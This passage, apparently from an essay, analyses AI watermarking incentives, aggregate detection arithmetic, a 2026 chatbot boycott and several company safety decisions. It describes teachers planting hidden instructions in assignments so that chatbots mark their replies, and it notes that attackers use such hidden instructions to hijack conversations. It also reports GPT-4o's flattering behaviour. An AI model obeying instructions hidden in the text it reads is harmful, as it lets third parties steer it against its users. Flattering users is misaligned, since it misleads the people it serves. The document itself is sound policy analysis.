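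Liu and colleagues' most unusual suggestion is aimed at teachers and conference organisers. A teacher hides instructions in an assignment, and if a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the instructions make it add a pattern to its reply that the teacher can detect. No AI company has to go first, because none has to mark all its text. Liu and colleagues report that early tests worked on the most advanced models. But a student can avoid detection by retyping the question without the hidden instructions. AI companies also have good reason to train chatbots to ignore hidden instructions, since attackers can use them to hijack a conversation. A chatbot that ignores all hidden instructions will ignore the teacher's too.

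None of these uses helps a reader find out where an unfamiliar text came from. Susser and colleagues would give up that goal for most purposes and use watermarks to measure how much AI content a university, journal or music service contains. They argue that employees would have less to fear if their employer learned only the total, and that people who post AI images would have no reason to remove a mark that could never get them penalized.

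This could eliminate the dilemma in the two-company model. Suppose nobody switches companies over a mark used only for totals, so a company that marks alone loses 2 instead of 10 and its rival gains only g. With g = 3, the company that marks alone has 101, compared with 100 if neither marks. If both mark, each has 104, while a company that left its rival to mark alone would have 103. Each company is therefore better off marking, whether or not the other does.

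Totals also require much less accuracy. Phan and colleagues give an example in which a platform checks a million documents, of which 0.1% carry a watermark. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 900 documents correctly and 999 wrongly, so most of its accusations would be false. But anyone who knows the detector's error rates can still work out the true share:

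(share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate) = (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%.

The result depends on accurate error rates. If the real false positive rate were 0.2%, the same calculation would give about 0.21%, twice the true share. Such an error matters much less when AI wrote a third of the documents.

This proposal has two serious difficulties. A detector that can count marked essays can also flag a single one, so users would have to trust that nobody would use it that way. AI companies also have little reason to publish the totals. Susser and colleagues accept this for homework and scientific papers, but expect companies to resist publishing totals less than labelling individual texts. They also think persuading a few large companies would be enough, because those companies produce so much of the content.

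### How readily people switch chatbots

The two-company model assumes that a company loses a tenth of its value if it is the only one to mark. A boycott in early 2026 gives some idea of whether this is realistic. Many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude because OpenAI had replaced Anthropic in a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

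*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, when OpenAI announced its deal, nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app as on the day before. Claude had been 124th in Apple's US App Store a month earlier and was now first. On 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

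Yet ChatGPT's daily users in the US were only 2% below the previous week's level. Deletions can rise sharply and still have little effect on the number of users, because few people delete an app on a normal day. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes it each day (an invented figure), tripling that rate for four days removes an extra 0.8% of users.

Claude's daily users in the US grew by about 27% over three days, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If that ratio also held in the US, ChatGPT lost less than half a percent of its audience there to Claude, even if every new Claude user came from ChatGPT.

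These figures suggest that most people don't leave a chatbot quickly, even during a well-publicised boycott. OpenAI's survey, in which nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less, may therefore have exaggerated the danger. If a company lost 2 instead of 10 by marking alone, a trust benefit of 3 would make going first worthwhile.

The comparison has limits, though. The data covers only a few days. People who stayed with ChatGPT in March risked nothing personally, whereas a student may fear expulsion if a university can detect a watermark. The people who switch may also be unusually valuable customers. Claude's in-app purchase revenue rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day.

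The boycott also shows that a company can gain users by taking a stand alone. In the two-company model, trust benefits both companies equally, but in March the goodwill went mainly to Anthropic. There was no sign of similar goodwill when Anthropic announced its watermark in August, perhaps because Claude's users saw the mark as a drawback and few others had any reason to reward the company for it.

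People may accept an identifying mark in a product they like. Liu and colleagues describe how Apple's iTunes Store put the buyer's name or email address into the songs it sold. Apple had removed copy protection from the whole catalogue by 2009 but kept the personal details in the files. The store still succeeded because the songs were cheap and easy to buy. But the risk to users was smaller there, since an honest buyer had little to fear from a record of the purchase.

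### Comparing the cases

| Feature | Feared cost | Measured cost | Stated reason for delay or limits | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT text watermark | Less use by nearly 30% of surveyed users | Unknown | Evasion, stigma, false positives | EU law, in the EU only |
| OpenAI's text classifier | False accusations | 9% of human test texts wrongly flagged | Low accuracy | OpenAI withdrew it instead |
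| Gemini text watermark | Worse replies | No significant change in ratings | None for marking | No comparable delay, but the public can't use the detector |
| Claude text watermark | Cancelled subscriptions | Dozens reported; no overall increase in the first days, according to Anthropic | Unknown | EU law |
| Labels on AI posts | Less engagement | 7% to 8% fewer likes on TikTok | Wrong labels on edited photos, in Meta's case | Only partly over |
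| Less agreeable ChatGPT | Fewer return visits | Slight fall in time spent, cause unclear | Release tests missed the flattery | Complaints, then a new default model |
| Character.AI's ban on chats for minors | Loss of teenage users | Unknown | Unknown | Lawsuits and political pressure |
| Meta's parental controls for chatbots | Unknown | Unknown | "Choice", according to staff | A change of policy amid lawsuits |

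When companies or researchers have measured a safety feature's downside, it has mostly been smaller than people feared. But they have usually measured what is easiest to measure, such as ratings of single replies. Nemecek and colleagues found a possible downside for code when they tested the SynthID-Text watermark on two open models. It affected prose no more than a change in the random numbers would, but it reduced the share of correct code by three percentage points on one model, with no measurable loss on the other. The watermark was nearly undetectable in code anyway, so a company could leave it out of code and lose very little.

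The text watermarks for ChatGPT and Claude fit the two-company model best. Neither company marked its chatbot's text until a law required both companies and their rivals to do so. Character.AI's ban also fits if lawsuits count as a kind of fine.

Google doesn't fit a model in which both companies are identical, but different payoffs could explain why it marked Gemini's text. Suppose that, with its detector closed to almost everyone, Google lost 1 by marking text and gained 2 from cleaner training data. It would then have marked its text whatever OpenAI did. Other companies can learn only so much from Google's example, because a company that opens its detector to teachers may lose more users than Google did.

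The flattering version of GPT-4o is a poor example of a company's reluctance to go first, because OpenAI didn't need its rivals' cooperation to test for sycophancy before release. Askell and colleagues recognise that a company may fail to cooperate without meaning to, because it doesn't foresee the consequences of neglecting safety. A fine might have made OpenAI more careful, but an agreement with Google would have helped only if someone had thought to include the test.

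Meta's refusal to add parental controls doesn't look like a coordination problem either. If Meta's employees understood Zuckerberg's reasons correctly, a promise from OpenAI and Character.AI to add the same controls would not have changed his mind.
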